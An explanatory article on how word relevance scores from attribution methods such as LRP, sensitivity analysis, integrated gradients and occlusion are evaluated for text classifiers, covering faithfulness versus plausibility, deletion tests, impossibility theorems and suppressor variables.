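# Testing word relevance scores without human labels: how attribution methods for text models are judged and ranked

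## What a word relevance score claims, and why human highlights cannot settle whether it is right

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. For a text model, it gives each word a relevance score, a number that estimates how much the word contributed to the output. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map, a copy of the text in which stronger colour marks higher relevance. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, which often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both put the features in the same order.

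Choosing among the methods therefore requires a way to check relevance scores. Comparing the scores with the words that people would highlight measures how sensible the scores look to people, not how well they describe the model.

### A newsgroup post in red and blue

The 20 Newsgroups corpus is a standard collection of posts to twenty online discussion groups, such as sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles, with each group treated as a class. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on 11,314 of these posts, then examined a sci.space test post that the classifiers labelled correctly. They coloured its words using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's output back through the network layer by layer to give each word a share of it. Red words counted towards a topic, and blue words counted against it.

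Their main classifier was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the text and keeps the strongest response of each. Its input is a series of word embeddings, each a list of 300 numbers that represents one word. An earlier training run on unlabelled text had produced these embeddings, and words with related meanings tend to have similar ones. This let the network respond to "weightlessness", a word in the post that never occurs in the classifier's training data.

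From the embeddings the network computes a summary vector $h(X)$ of the whole text $X$, and from that vector a class score for each topic $k$:

$$s(k, X) = w_k \cdot h(X) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are weights that the network learned for topic $k$. A last step, the softmax, converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(k \mid X) = \frac{\exp s(k, X)}{\sum_{k'} \exp s(k', X)}$$

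The probability of a topic also depends on the scores of the other topics. Suppose a classifier has only two topics and gives them class scores of 2 and 1 for some text, so the leading topic has a probability of 0.73. If blanking out a word lowers the other topic's score to 0 and leaves the leading topic's at 2, the probability rises to 0.88, although the evidence for the leading topic has not changed. An explanation of the probability can therefore differ from an explanation of the class score, and LRP starts from the class score.

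An attribution method explains one class at a time, the target class, which need not be the class the model chose. For example, Arras and colleagues coloured the same post once for sci.space and once for sci.med. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, write the relevance of the word at position $t$ for class $k$ in text $X$ as a function $\phi(t, k, X)$. If $\phi(t, k, X)$ is larger than $\phi(t', k, X)$, then the word at $t$ contributed more than the word at $t'$ to the model's actual or potential decision for $k$. This claim is only about the model, not about what a reader would find important.

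Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the class score would change if each number in a word's embedding moved slightly. Sensitivity analysis, which early studies usually compared with LRP, takes the squared length of this gradient as the word's score. Because a squared length cannot be negative, the score can mark a word as influential without showing in which direction. LRP scores can be positive or negative. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, a shorter paper on the same post by Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), gives the word "ride" as an example. For target classes other than rec.motorcycles, LRP gave it a strongly negative score, while sensitivity analysis gave it a faintly positive one.

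The longer paper also tests a simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine that works from word frequencies. It was about as accurate as the network (80.10% against 80.19%), but its heat map looked much worse. With sci.med as the target class, "the", "is" and "of" came out as very relevant, while "sickness", "mental" and "distress" counted against medicine. Arras and colleagues concluded that, subjectively, the network was better at identifying relevant words. But a linear classifier's class score is a sum of one term per word plus a constant, and LRP returns those terms with the constant shared out evenly, so the heat map shows exactly how the classifier reached its score. It looks wrong because the classifier learned odd weights, and a heat map that looked more sensible would have described the classifier less accurately.

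### "Kolstad"

The standard terms for this difference are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Poerner and colleagues give an example of how human highlights can differ from the evidence a classifier uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the 20 Newsgroups corpus, 11 of them in sci.electronics posts, so a classifier trained on the corpus has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. In a post by Joel Kolstad about measuring distance with radio frequencies, LRP marked the name as relevant and the human annotator did not. The annotator was right that a surname has nothing to do with electronics, but the LRP heat map probably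 describes the classifier better.

The count of 11 in 13 describes the corpus, so it makes reliance on the name likely but doesn't prove it. LRP's mark on "Kolstad" doesn't prove it either, because whether to trust LRP is the question. Anyone can check what the linear classifier relies on by looking up its weights. Among its most relevant words for sci.space were "pat", "henry" and "nicho". Arras and colleagues found that 79.1% of the 201 training occurrences of "henry" are in sci.space posts, and that "nicho" appears only in nine posts from that group. So at least one classifier of newsgroup posts did pick up names from this corpus.

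Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, worse than an obviously silly one, because it gives the judge no reason to suspect it.

### Why human highlights do not settle the matter

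Poerner and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on human judgments. Human labour is expensive, so the benchmarks stay small and cover few domains. More importantly, in their view, a good attribution method should reflect what the model attends to, while human highlights show only what people attend to.

Both reasons apply to the benchmark that Poerner and colleagues used for comparison, which comes from *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018). Two electrical engineers and two physicians volunteered to annotate 100 documents on electronics and 100 on medicine. They were asked to highlight words without which a reader could not recognise the main topic. No model was involved. Poerner and colleagues used 188 of these documents and, for each classifier, dropped the ones it got wrong, which left between 137 and 150.

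People also disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well annotators agreed on the highlighted words in two hate-speech datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the English dataset and 0.62 for the Portuguese one. Judging hate speech is more subjective than judging whether a post concerns electronics, so these figures may overstate the disagreement in topic classification. Still, a majority vote over such highlights hides a good deal of disagreement.

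More careful annotation would not repair the mismatch with the model, as an experiment in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* by Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) makes plain. They trained a model built on BERT, a widely used language network, to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. Then they replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the samples, where random picking among four options would have matched about a quarter of the time, and in most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Any human annotator would highlight words in the question. A faithful method might give those words scores close to zero. (Strictly, the result shows that the model could do without the question, which is not quite the same as ignoring the question when it is there. Either way, the human answer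 is a poor key for marking the scores.)

Ju and colleagues still see some value in human highlights. Gradient and deletion methods receive no human annotation, so where their scores resemble human highlights, the resemblance may well come from the model. A match is therefore weak evidence for a method. Ranking methods by their agreement with highlights would also penalise mismatches, which are not evidence against a method, so highlights are useless for ranking. There is also some evidence that agreement with humans can conflict with faithfulness to the model in practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared several forms of highlighting and found that, for pairs of text spans, agreement with human annotation traded off against comprehensiveness, a faithfulness measure based on how far the model's confidence drops when the highlighted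 words are removed.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations by whether they help people do a job, and they use a thought experiment to show why. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking explanations, and they perform better, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgment out of evaluations of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

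### Attempts at an exact definition

Jacovi and Goldberg say that "accurately reflects the reasoning process" is more an intuition than a definition of faithfulness. They found three assumptions behind the tests others had used. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Others assume that a model treats similar inputs alike only if it reasons similarly about them. Tests of heat maps assume linearity, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg endorse none of these assumptions, and the last is false for a phrase like "not good", where the effect of each word depends on the other. They also expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want methods graded by how faithful they are for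 particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than judged as either faithful or unfaithful.

Three years later, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which deals with explanations written in sentences, quoted an earlier survey as saying that the field still had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. The paper adds that existing tests look only at a model's outputs, so they measure whether the model is consistent with itself, not what happens inside it. This objection has less force against relevance scores. A written explanation is supposed to describe a line of thought, but a relevance score concerns a word's influence on an output, which can be observed from outside the model.

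A recent definition builds on exactly that. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), at the company Guide Labs, propose two conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Both are relative to a chosen family of interventions, such as replacing single words with a mask symbol. The first condition is agreement. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in the class score that actually follows an intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the change that one would predict from the relevance scores alone. Then for every intervention in the family

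$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$ fixed in advance. Suppose a post has a class score of 5 for sci.space, and a method gives "orbit" a relevance of 3. The prediction is that the score falls to 2 without that word. If it falls only to 4.5, perhaps because "shuttle" carries the decision just as well, the error is 2.5, and the scores fail at any tolerance below that. The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise its response to a text with a hole in it may reflect confusion at the hole and not the importance of the missing word.

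An earlier measure called infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, is a forerunner of agreement. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the average squared gap between predicted and actual changes. Madsen and colleagues add a bound on each error and, most importantly, the validity condition. They use agreement and validity to classify the failures of existing methods. Gradients violate agreement because the effect of a tiny change to an embedding need not match the effect of removing the word. Methods that blank words out violate validity because blanked-out words rarely appear in the training data of ordinary models.

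The definition is exact enough to check, but it has drawbacks. Scores that are faithful for the removal of one word may be unfaithful for the removal of ten, so a claim that a method is faithful must also state which removals it covers. Validity also depends on how the model was trained, which no attribution method can change. On a strict reading, scores for an ordinary newsgroup classifier could predict the effect of every deletion perfectly and still not count as faithful. The validity condition suits Guide Labs, whose own language model is trained on masked text and so meets the condition for masking by design. Most research on word relevance concerns models that were not trained this way.

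### Substitutes for the missing answer key

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a trained network's decision, so there are no correct relevance scores to compare with, and every test needs a substitute. One is to delete the highest-scored words and record how far the output falls. Another is to use text in which the location of the relevant words is known. For example, testers can join sentences from posts on different topics and check whether the top score lands in the right part. A third is to use a model whose rule is known, either because someone built it by hand or because someone planted an artificial pattern in the training data that decides the label. The last is to use the scores in a second task and count good results there in their favour.

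Arras and colleagues divide their tests into intrinsic and extrinsic validation. Intrinsic validation deletes words and measures the effect on the classifier that the scores explain. They use it to compare attribution methods on one model. It cannot compare the explanations of two models, because removing the same word may affect one classifier far more than another. For that, they use extrinsic validation, in which a separate classifier, shared across models, works with representations built from the relevance scores. Tests with a known location or a known rule fit neither category well, because they need no outside classifier but do need outside knowledge of where the evidence lies.

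That outside knowledge often comes from people. The topic label of each fragment in a mixed document is a human label, even though nobody highlights individual words. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such labels, as they do with highlights, because they bring in expectations of what the model should do. The same objection applies to the early deletion tests, since Arras and colleagues used the true class of each post as the target class. Poerner and colleagues concede that their ground truth is imperfect, because a positive review may well contain a negative sentence. They advise against taking the absolute accuracies at face value, but argue that comparisons between methods are still valid because every method is scored against the same imperfect ground truth. This argument holds as long as the flaws do not favour one method over another.

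## What sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation compute, and what follows from the definitions

Attribution methods measure different things, so we can predict some of their disagreements from the formulas alone. In these formulas, $s$ is the target class's score for a text $X$, $e_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, $e_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th number in that embedding, and $R_t$ is the word's relevance score.

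### Methods that use the gradient

Sensitivity analysis (SA) takes the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each number in a word's embedding, squares these derivatives and adds them up:

$$R_t = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{t,i}}\right)^2 = \|\nabla_{e_t} s\|^2$$

The derivatives make up the word's gradient, so the sum of their squares is the gradient's squared length. Some studies use the length itself (the gradient L2 norm), which ranks the words in the same order. Over a whole text, the SA scores add up to the squared length of the full gradient. SA therefore divides the steepness of the class score among the words, rather than the score itself. In their newsgroup study, Arras and colleagues call steepness a relatively weak proxy for the score.

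Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the number it belongs to before adding, which amounts to a dot product:

$$R_t = \nabla_{e_t} s \cdot e_t = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{t,i}}\, e_{t,i}$$

Gradient × input can be negative. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. It assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same between that input and zero. This assumption fails when the score levels off. Suppose the class score rises one for one with a word's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat, and the word has a value of 3. The slope at 3 is zero, so gradient × input gives the word no relevance, although setting its value to zero would lower the score by 1.

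Integrated gradients deals with this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. For text, the usual baseline is a sequence of all-zero embeddings:

$$R_t = e_t \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} s(\alpha X)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha X$ is the text with every embedding scaled by $\alpha$. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct relevance of 1. Poerner and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps. The word scores add up to the difference between the class score of the text and that of the baseline, a property called completeness. A drawback is that most points on the line correspond to no real text, since no word's embedding is 40% of the embedding of "orbit".

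### Methods that alter the text

Occlusion sets one word's embedding to zero and records how far the class score falls:

$$R_t = s(X) - s(X_{e_t = 0})$$

Blanking out a word measures its effect directly, whereas gradient × input estimates it, but this takes an extra run of the model for every word. It also misses redundant evidence. If either "orbit" or "shuttle" alone would give a post its full score for sci.space, blanking out just one of them changes nothing, so both get a relevance of zero. Poerner and colleagues therefore also tested a version that blanks out longer stretches of text containing the word and averages the changes. Other variants delete the word instead of blanking it out, or record the change in probability instead of class score.

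LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights are the relevance scores. The original version treats a text as an unordered bag of words, which does not suit networks that depend on word order. Poerner and colleagues adapted it into a version called LIMSSE, which draws 3,000 substrings of one to six words from the text. It then fits one weight per word so that the weights in each substring add up as closely as possible to the class score for that substring.

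### Passing the class score backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts at the output, where the neuron for the target class gets a relevance equal to its class score and all other output neurons get zero. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning the relevances in every layer add up to the class score.

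Suppose neuron $j$ adds up its inputs $a_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$, plus a constant $b_j$ called the bias, to reach a total $z_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed to that total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

For example, take a neuron without a bias whose inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, for a total of 2. If its relevance is 1, the inputs get 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The small number $\epsilon$ limits the scores when the contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 total 0.01, so without $\epsilon$ the inputs would get 300 and −299. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 doubles the denominator and halves both scores. Their sum falls from 1 to 0.5, so conservation holds only approximately.

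The bias raises a similar question, because it contributes to the total but belongs to no word. In their newsgroup study, Arras and colleagues shared the bias and the stabiliser equally among the inputs, which keeps the sum exact. Poerner and colleagues assigned the bias its own share, so that part of the class score never reaches the words.

The convolutional network for newsgroup posts needs two more rules. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function, which transforms a neuron's total before the neuron passes it on. At the max-pooling layer, which picks out each filter's strongest response, the position with that response gets all the relevance. A word that gave no filter its strongest response therefore has a relevance of exactly zero, which is why Arras and colleagues' heat maps for this network colour so few words. Finally, LRP adds up the relevances of the 300 numbers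 in a word's embedding to score the word.

DeepLIFT, a method that often appears in the same comparisons, uses a similar backward pass to explain the difference between the class score of the text and that of a baseline. Writing a bar over values that the network computes for the baseline, its rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i - \bar a_i)\, w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar z_j}\, R_j$$

### Three words scored by hand

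A linear classifier shows the difference between LRP and SA without any layers in the way. Suppose that each word has a single value, such as a weighted word count, that the class score for sci.space is the sum of weight times value, and that there is no bias. A post contains three words:

| Word | Weight | Value | LRP | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| the | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |
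| patient | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 0.8 | 11 |

LRP gives each word its weight times its value, and the results add up to the class score of 0.8. SA gives each word its squared weight, and the results add up to 11, which is unrelated to the score. SA ranks "the" first, although it adds only 0.3 to the score. SA also gives "orbit" and "patient" the same relevance, although one raises the score by 2 and the other lowers it by 1.5.

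Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and occlusion all give the same three numbers as LRP. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that these methods and DeepLIFT always agree on a linear model. They also found that the methods agreed almost perfectly on a shallow network that classified film reviews, because the network behaved almost linearly. Neither comparison included SA.

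SA correctly measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, but relevance scores are meant to measure how much each input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of measure local and the second global, and illustrate the difference with two investments. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and that someone puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But the first investment supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. The local measure also makes less sense for text, because a writer can add or remove a word but cannot shift its embedding slightly.

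### When LRP and gradient × input coincide

Most early text networks were not linear, but many used only one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive totals on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For such networks, LRP with the epsilon rule and no stabiliser gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this by applying the rule to two layers in succession. Let neuron $i$ feed the neurons $j$, which feed an output neuron $k$ with relevance $a_k$. Then

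$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \cdot a_k = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

where the sum runs over the neurons $j$ that are active. The activations $a_j$ and $a_k$ cancel. What remains is the input $a_i$ times the sum of products of weights along the paths to the output, and that sum is the gradient. Max-pooling does not disturb the result, because gradients also flow only through the position with the strongest response.

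Ancona and colleagues show more generally that, for any activation function $f$, LRP is the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$ at every neuron. The ratio and the slope are equal for a ReLU, both 1 when it is active and both 0 when it is inactive. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that computing LRP as gradient × input involves no fractions, so it needs no stabiliser and avoids the distortion a stabiliser causes.

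The equivalence with gradient × input also requires the bias to count in the denominators and keep its own share of the relevance, as in Poerner and colleagues' version. The newsgroup study gave that share to the words as well. If the three-word classifier had a bias of 0.3, the newsgroup study's version would give the words 2.1, 0.4 and −1.4, which add up to the new class score of 1.1, while gradient × input would still give 2, 0.3 and −1.5.

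On a convolutional network, apart from the bias and the stabiliser, LRP and SA differ only in how they use the same gradient. LRP multiplies it by the embedding and keeps the sign, while SA squares it. If LRP beats SA on such a network, the result supports gradient × input just as much, and is not evidence that passing relevance back layer by layer has an advantage of its own.

### Why LSTMs are different

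An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word and updates a memory at each step. It controls the memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to set how much of it to keep. The gates and the activation functions each break the equivalence.

The signals usually pass through the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is 0.07 but the ratio $f(z)/z$ is 0.48, so LRP passes back about seven times as much as the gradient does. The gates use the sigmoid function, which is worse for LRP because its value at zero is 0.5, so the ratio grows without limit as the input approaches zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50.

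Multiplication causes a separate problem. If a neuron's output is a gate value times a signal value, $z_g \cdot z_s$, then gradient × input assigns the full product to the gate and the full product again to the signal, so the total relevance doubles at every such step instead of being conserved.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a simple rule that solves both problems. The signal takes all the relevance and the gate takes none:

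$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

Their reason is that the gate has already scaled the signal in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layers above. Poerner and colleagues describe the same rule as treating gates as weights that change from word to word.

Under this rule, a word that acts only by closing a gate receives no relevance for doing so. Negation could work this way, with "not" blocking the signal from "good". In the sentiment network that Arras and colleagues studied, however, LRP did give relevance to negations, and its sign depended on the words that followed. With "very negative" as the target class, "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" and positive relevance before "worth". So at least part of the effect of negation in this network passed through the signals.

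Other rules are possible. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, list three. One splits the relevance equally, one splits it in proportion to the values of gate and signal, and one in proportion to their absolute values. The proportional split can go badly wrong when the two values have opposite signs. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, the sum is 0.1, so the gate would get nine times the available relevance and the signal minus eight times. "LRP" is therefore not a single method for LSTMs, and a result for one rule need not hold for another. Arras, Osman and colleagues also dismiss Ancona and colleagues' LSTM results for LRP as inconclusive, because Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradients at the multiplications. (The same comparison includes contextual decomposition, a method only for LSTMs, which splits the network's final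 state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else.)

### The prediction for words that count against a class

Reversing the sign of a class score reverses the sign of every derivative but doesn't change the squared derivatives that SA uses as relevance scores. A two-class model whose scores are exact opposites, $s$ for "positive" and $-s$ for "negative", therefore has the same SA heat map for both classes.

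SA may still do reasonably well at finding the words that support a class, because in many texts the most influential words do support the class that the model chose. But it should fail at finding words that count against a class, because its lowest scores go to words with little influence, while the opposing words rank higher, possibly at the very top. Methods with signed scores, such as LRP and gradient × input, should give their lowest scores to the opposing words. Removing those words should then raise the class score, which deletion tests can check.

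Arras, Montavon and colleagues encountered this problem with their sentiment network, which sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They scored every word in 2,210 test sentences with "very positive" as the target class. SA's ten highest-scored words included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and its lowest included "into", "that" and "of". LRP's highest included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and its lowest included "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame".

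LRP's list looks more sensible, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, and its top ten also included "wall" and "screen". SA's list matches what the formula predicts, with strongly positive and strongly negative words at the top and neutral words at the bottom. Common function words had small gradients in this network and came last, so "the" comes first in the three-word example only because of the numbers chosen for that example.

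### No list of scores can predict every removal

The formulas give a reason not to use SA for questions about whether a word raises or lowers a score, but they do not show which of the other methods is best. One reason is that one number per word is too simple to describe a model in which words interact. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not good" a class score of −1, "good" alone a score of 1, and "not" alone or an empty text a score of 0. Removing "not" raises the score by 2, so its relevance should be −2. Removing "good" raises the score by 1, so its relevance should be −1. Removing both also raises the score by 1, so the two relevances should add up to −1, but they add up to −3.

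Ancona and colleagues generalised this into a condition they call sensitivity-$n$, which requires the relevances in every set of $n$ inputs to add up to the change in the output when the whole set is removed. They proved that none of the methods they analysed can meet the condition for all values of $n$ unless the model is linear. By construction, occlusion meets it when one input is removed, and integrated gradients meets it when all inputs are removed together. A test that removes one word therefore favours occlusion, while a test that removes many may favour integrated gradients. In their experiments, occlusion became steadily less accurate as the sets grew.

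### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who tries to infer from a relevance score how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether its output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly. Their main theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the others.

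The theorem also has premises about the model and the inputs. The family of possible models must be rich enough to contain the piecewise linear functions that the proof needs, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. The inputs must be continuous, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Under these premises, any rule for inferring the model's behaviour from the score satisfies

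$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping the user's hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case values over all models in the family. A coin flip achieves equality, so the score does no better than that in the worst case.

One feature is enough to show the core of the proof. Let its baseline value be 0 and its actual value 1. Between these values, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both outputs increase by 1 overall, so completeness requires a relevance of 1 for both, even though near the actual input one is rising and the other is falling. The score depends on the model's behaviour at the distant baseline, and a flexible model can behave in any way there without changing its behaviour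 near the actual input.

Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages. For a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. They ran no experiments on text.

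The theorem limits what users can infer from integrated-gradients scores. Sarpong and Commey's survey summarises it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's conditions. Users can't safely conclude from a word's positive integrated-gradients score that moving its embedding a little further in the same direction, or swapping in a word with a similar embedding, would raise the class score. But most tests of word scores concern removal, which is a jump to the baseline rather than a small step near the input. For a text of one word, completeness makes the score exactly equal to the effect of blanking the word out. For longer texts, completeness fixes only the total, so experiments are needed to find out whether individual scores predict the effects of individual removals. Bilodeau and colleagues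 expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two.

The theorem also does not cover SA, LIME or occlusion, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is always reliable for sufficiently small changes. LRP's scores add up to the class score, which meets the theorem's definition of completeness only if the baseline has a score of zero. This holds for ReLU networks without biases, but doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, so these networks are too restricted to meet the theorem's premise about rich models. The theorem therefore does not apply to LRP, but that does not guarantee that LRP's scores are right.

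Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. They calculate that a reliable answer about small changes to ten image pixels could take about 20,000 runs. Measuring the effect of removing one word, a method called occlusion, takes one extra run. Measuring the effect of removing groups of words is harder because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional word.

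*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the proof was checked in the Lean proof language. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires only that equally good models exist that rank the features differently. If "orbit" and "shuttle" nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on "orbit" and another may produce one that relies on "shuttle". A ranking that stays the same for both classifiers and puts the two words in a definite order must be wrong about one of the classifiers. The theorem therefore limits claims about which words matter for a task in general. It does not prevent a method from ranking the words correctly for one trained model, which is what faithfulness tests examine.

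### Suppressor variables

Even a perfectly faithful score can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, build on a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues about inputs that carry no information about the answer but still help a model to find it. In their basic example, the answer $z$ is either 1 or −1. One input is $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise, and the other is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The second input is useless by itself. But a linear model with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the noise and recovers the answer exactly:

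$$x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

The input $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, and a word could be one too. Suppose every sci.space post contains "orbit" once, and a mail program adds a footer containing "orbit" and "unsubscribe" to a random half of all posts. A classifier that subtracts the count of "unsubscribe" from the count of "orbit" identifies the space posts perfectly. In a space post with the footer, LRP gives "orbit" a relevance of 2 and "unsubscribe" a relevance of −1, even though "unsubscribe" is equally common in every newsgroup.

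Wilming and colleagues adopt a definition on which a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the answer. They then work out what popular methods do with two inputs whose noise has a correlation of $c$. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs. Whenever $c$ is not zero, the suppressor gets a weight. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the first input, its weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the informative input, and SA would give it nearly six times the relevance.

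Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and pixel flipping (the image version of a deletion test) all give the suppressor some importance. Standard LRP does too, because on a linear model it returns weight times value. The methods that give it zero all use statistics of the training data. The simplest, from Haufe and colleagues, replaces each weight with the covariance between its input and the model's output. In the footer example, the output is the topic, which does not covary with "unsubscribe", so the word gets zero.

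Whether this counts against LRP depends on what the scores are for. Wilming and colleagues treat any importance given to a suppressor as an error, and they extend the criticism to deletion tests. If the scores are meant to be faithful to the classifier, giving "unsubscribe" a nonzero score is correct, because the classifier uses the word and blanking it out changes the class score. A score of zero would misdescribe the classifier, even though it would describe the corpus accurately. The result does mean that a heat map can't be read as a list of words associated with a topic. It also suggests one way a well-trained linear classifier could end up with odd weights like those for "the" and "sickness" in the newsgroup study.

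The proofs cover a linear model with two inputs and a suppressor that is independent of the answer. Few words are completely independent of a text's topic, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct importance of a suppressor is unclear once it carries a little information. Still, even a partial suppressor is a problem for tests that judge a word's relevance by the topic of its passage, because a method can score badly for correctly reporting that the model used a word from a passage on another topic.

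## Deleting words and watching the classifier

A deletion test checks relevance scores without asking people which words matter. If a word contributed a lot to the class score, removing it should change the score a lot. The tester ranks every word in a text by its relevance score, then removes the top word, then the second as well, and so on, rerunning the classifier after each removal. Plotting the class score against the number of words removed gives a curve, and the attribution method whose curve falls fastest ranks highest.

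In the simplest case, the three-word sci.space classifier gave its post a class score of 0.8, with contributions of 2 from "orbit", 0.3 from "the" and −1.5 from "patient". Removing "orbit", which LRP ranks first, lowers the score from 0.8 to −1.2, while removing "the", which SA ranks first, lowers it only to 0.5.

Removing the lowest-ranked words first tests the other end of the ranking. LRP ranks "patient" last, and removing it raises the score to 2.3, as it should for a word that counts against the class. SA gives "orbit" and "patient" the same relevance, so the choice of which to remove first is random. Removing "patient" raises the score to 2.3, but removing "orbit" lowers it to −1.2.

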